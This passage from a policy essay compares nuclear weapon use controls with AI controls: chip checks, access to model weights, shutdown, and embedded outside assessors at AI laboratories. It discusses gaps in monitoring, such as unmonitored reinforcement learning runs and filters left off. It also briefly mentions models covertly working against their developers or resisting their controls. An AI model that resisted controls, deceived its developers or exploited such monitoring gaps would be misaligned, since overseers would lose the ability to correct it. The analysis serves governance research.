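| Locks in Europe | President Kennedy | US commanders and allied crews | Codes might not arrive in war | Delay | Locks let commanders disperse their weapons |
| Minuteman enable code | Robert McNamara, by Blair's account | Strategic Air Command | Locks might block a wartime order | Installed but inactive, if Blair is right | A plan to save on crews |
| Missile submarines | Dick Cheney in the US, nobody in Britain | The two navies | Crews deserved trust, and codes might not arrive | Exemption | In the US, an outside review and a device that caused no delay |
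| Predelegation | Presidents, whose own approval was the control | Senior commanders | Nobody might be left to give the order | Lawful release in advance | Narrower orders in 1968, and a reported rollback in about 1993 |
| AI chips | Nvidia for some foreign customers, and Congress if its bill passes | Cloud companies | Tracking might not work, and hackers might seize an off-switch | Delay and looser wording | Political pressure over smuggling |
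| Model weights | The laboratories themselves | Their researchers | Slower work, and rivals who take less care | Exemption for insiders with access | Nothing so far |
| Shutdown | The US government, and Anthropic in its promise to pause | AI companies | Stopping one company leaves its rivals running | Withdrawal of the promise | A legal order, which Anthropic obeyed |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic | Department of Defense | A supplier should not restrict lawful uses | Refusal | Unsettled, because the courts disagree |

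The objections to nuclear and AI controls are more alike than the relationships between the operators and those who impose the controls. In every row of the table, someone argued that the control would get in the way of legitimate use, often with some merit. But Kennedy outranked his generals, while an AI laboratory can rewrite its own rules and the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic. The nuclear record should be the best guide where an operator can delay the controlling authority but not dismiss it, as with a federal shutdown order or a chip law that binds American companies.

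The nuclear and AI cases also look alike partly because people compare Minuteman only with the safety rules that AI companies object to. The companies presumably follow many other rules without complaint.

### Four predictions

Most of the AI evidence was public before anyone could use it to test these predictions, so a good fit proves little. It matters more what evidence would count against each prediction.

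Operators will seek exemptions for the systems they hold themselves. The US Navy accepted locks on depth charges stored ashore but not on the missiles its own crews took to sea. The closest AI match is Anthropic's decision to exclude employees with access to the weights from its security standard. Nvidia's demand that location checks apply only outside the United States looks similar but is weaker evidence, because the checks enforce export rules and would find fewer violations inside the country, and because American cloud companies are not known to have asked for the exemption.

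In a newer example, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce will assess how OpenAI tests its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only on released models. The prediction would be less credible if American cloud companies voluntarily adopted location checks, or if a laboratory imposed its strictest access rules on its senior researchers first.

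Executives and officials will count controls as installed before they are active. McNamara believed the Minuteman locks were active, and Anthropic published a risk assessment while its contractors' filters were off. In 2026, researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that when the testing began, nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs. The gap shows that a company can have a monitoring system and still leave important activity unmonitored, but it does not show that OpenAI misled anyone. Surprise checks at several companies would count against the prediction if they found controls working as widely as the companies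 had stated.

Codes and permissions will gradually pass to the people on site, because the delays affect them. Minuteman launch centres held their own enable code until 1977. If Ellsberg was right, Eisenhower's limited instructions led a major in South Korea to think he could start a nuclear war. The evidence for AI is thin. Anthropic's users got into the habit of approving Claude's commands automatically, and one speaker has said that some researchers keep model weights on their laptops.

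According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages and would approve access customer by customer. Nuclear history suggests that officials running such a scheme would tire of individual approvals and let the company decide most cases. This prediction would look wrong if they were still approving customers one at a time after several years and a few emergencies.

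Finally, operators will accept a control when it benefits them. SAC moved the Minuteman code to save on crews, and companies support Nvidia's Sentry, which gives them a switch of their own. Almost anything can count as a benefit, including a better reputation, so anyone testing this prediction has to name the benefit beforehand, such as permission to export, lower staffing costs or faster approval of new models. If a company accepted an expensive limit without any such benefit, a legal order or a recent scandal, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

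### Limits of the analogy

Critics of nuclear analogies for AI mostly focus on how the technology spreads. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences matter more than the similarities. Other countries can easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They also point out that private firms lead the AI industry. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

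This is a strong argument against expecting an AI non-proliferation treaty to work like the nuclear one. It is a weaker argument against comparing use controls, which concern how lawful holders behave, but several of the differences still affect the predictions.

The most important difference is that people can copy a model's weights. A lock on a stolen warhead gives soldiers time to recover it, but nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of a stolen model. This makes an exemption for insiders more dangerous than the Navy's exemption was. It also makes exemptions more likely, because a laboratory, unlike the Navy, can point to careless rivals as a reason to relax its own precautions.

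AI also has no single dangerous act that a control could block. A PAL blocks arming, which has only one purpose, but the same AI system could help a scientist find a drug or help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, as Klyman and Piliero note. A control must therefore either block every use or depend on a judgement about each one. People can dispute such judgements, as happened with "mass surveillance" at the Pentagon, which also strengthens the prediction about exemptions.

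Some holders of AI chips are adversaries, such as smugglers, who will not petition for an exemption or accept a location check in return for some benefit. The predictions about bargaining therefore do not apply to them. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a weapon seized by force, and Wiesner told Kennedy that the locks of 1962 could not fully protect against that.

Adversaries might still adopt a control that they operate themselves. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants a "permissive action link for AI" that competitors would also choose to use. PALs suited both governments because each could keep its own codes. This makes them a good precedent for sharing a tool like Sentry with China, but a poor one for selling China chips that stop working when Washington withholds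 a licence.

Companies can use AI controls every day and check them remotely, unlike a lock that matters only in a nuclear war. This should weaken the prediction that people will mistake inactive controls for active ones, provided someone checks, which nobody did with the contractors' filters. But daily use also makes a control more annoying and its alarms more routine, which strengthens the prediction that permissions will gradually shift to the people on site.

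Competition mostly strengthens the predictions that operators will seek exemptions and will want something in return for accepting controls, because a company that alone accepts a costly limit may lose customers to its rivals. But competition can also spread controls. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in response. The nuclear record has no example of one armed service volunteering for a lock because another had.

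A wrongful stop also does a different kind of harm when the system is a commercial AI service. A nuclear lock might block a valid launch order only once, in the middle of a nuclear war. Mistaken stops of a commercial AI service will be far more common, but they usually cost only money. Governments and insurers know how to compensate people for frequent, measurable losses, which strengthens the prediction that operators will accept controls if they get something in return. This reasoning does not extend to a military system in the middle of an operation, where the old fear of a weapon that fails when needed still applies.

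The nuclear record offers no guidance on a system that resists its own controls, and all four predictions are about people. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

The same article argues that nobody may be able to tell when AI has crossed a critical threshold. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and AI has no equivalent. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a safeguard starts only when a model becomes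 dangerous enough, and the operator judges when that has happened, the safeguard can stay inactive without anyone breaking a rule. This strengthens the second prediction.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders made a difference in two of the nuclear cases. Holifield's subcommittee found that American custody meant little on allied airfields, and the Kirkpatrick committee ended the US Navy's exemption. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further in one respect by promising assessors the same access as an employee. Both promises followed OpenAI's disclosures about the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

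Anthropic first turned to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture therefore has an obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic, whereas the Kirkpatrick committee did not depend on the Navy for its next contract.

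On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the employees' conclusions. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

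Three weeks later METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore knows that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but cannot check much of the reasoning.

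Heavy redaction does not show that Anthropic controlled the result. An earlier METR review had weaker formal protection, because Anthropic could have vetoed all of it. The company still redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Those reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report. Assessors with deeper access learn more commercial secrets, so they will have to leave more out.

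OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company set out principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but the public may not hear of a problem until OpenAI has fixed it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors.

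| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | One training run at first, with the second assessment agreed only provisionally |
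| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and delivered a limited pilot in November, which fits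 the prediction that controls are counted too early. But it called the pilot a first phase, and the assessors published the pilot's limits, so nobody is uninformed in the way McNamara was.

Apollo's terms show how much these arrangements depend on what assessors may disclose. According to Mowshowitz's account of the terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will likewise publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights may be more valuable than another month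 on site, because they turn a hidden gap into a public exemption that critics can attack, as they attacked the Navy's.

Short visits can miss a control that fails the week after the assessors leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. If assessors had checked the contractors' platform at Anthropic that often, the filters would probably have been off for about three months at most, instead of eleven.

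Some AI safeguards are also easier to check than others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Her objection is serious for Apollo's work on models that deceive their developers. It matters less for checks that resemble inspections of nuclear locks, such as whether a filter is on, who can access the weights and how many training runs have a monitor.

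Under published terms such as Transluce's, assessors can report and escalate a problem but cannot veto a release or a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. The Kirkpatrick committee had no power over the Navy either. Its advice took effect because Cheney turned it into an order, and no official yet has a clear duty to do the same with an AI assessor's findings.

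### Measuring, moving and paying for controls

Inspectors should measure whether a control is active, because Minuteman would have passed an inspection that only counted installed controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly lists whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments among the factors that affect AI risk. A company could publish the share of conversations, training runs or requests for the weights that a working control covered.

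A modest sample is enough to support such a figure. If one conversation in a hundred had no working filter, a random check of 300 conversations would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the sample has to cover every system the company runs. Anthropic had not considered its contractors' platform a source of risk, so a sample drawn only from the systems it considered risky would have missed the problem there. Someone independent should therefore list the systems to be sampled. Sampling conversations can't show whether a shutdown would work, but shutdown drills can test that.

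Holding the code outside the launch centre worked for Minuteman because the code arrived with the launch order. A laboratory could copy this by having someone outside the research team approve access to the weights as part of approving the project, so that researchers do not have to make a second request. The approver must also be hard to pressure. An approver who reports to the same manager as the researcher provides little more separation than keeping the code in a safe in the launch centre.

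The advice is reversed for shutdown, because needing permission from a distant authority would slow the safe action. The person on duty should have the authority to stop a system. It would do little harm if control over shutdown drifted to the people on site, as long as they are not also the only people who can restart the system.

Governments can also pay some of the operator's costs. In the earlier shutdown example, stopping was worthwhile for society if the chance of a real emergency was above 1%, but for the company only if it was above 5%. If a public fund repaid $80 million of the company's $100 million loss, the company's threshold would fall to $20 million divided by $2 billion, or 1%. Making the company liable for $10 billion of the harm would have the same effect, if it could pay. The fund should never cover the whole loss, because the company would then have no reason to avoid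 needless stops.

Incentives can also include permission to export chips that carry a control. None of these incentives would persuade a smuggler, who already has the chips and has no licence to lose.
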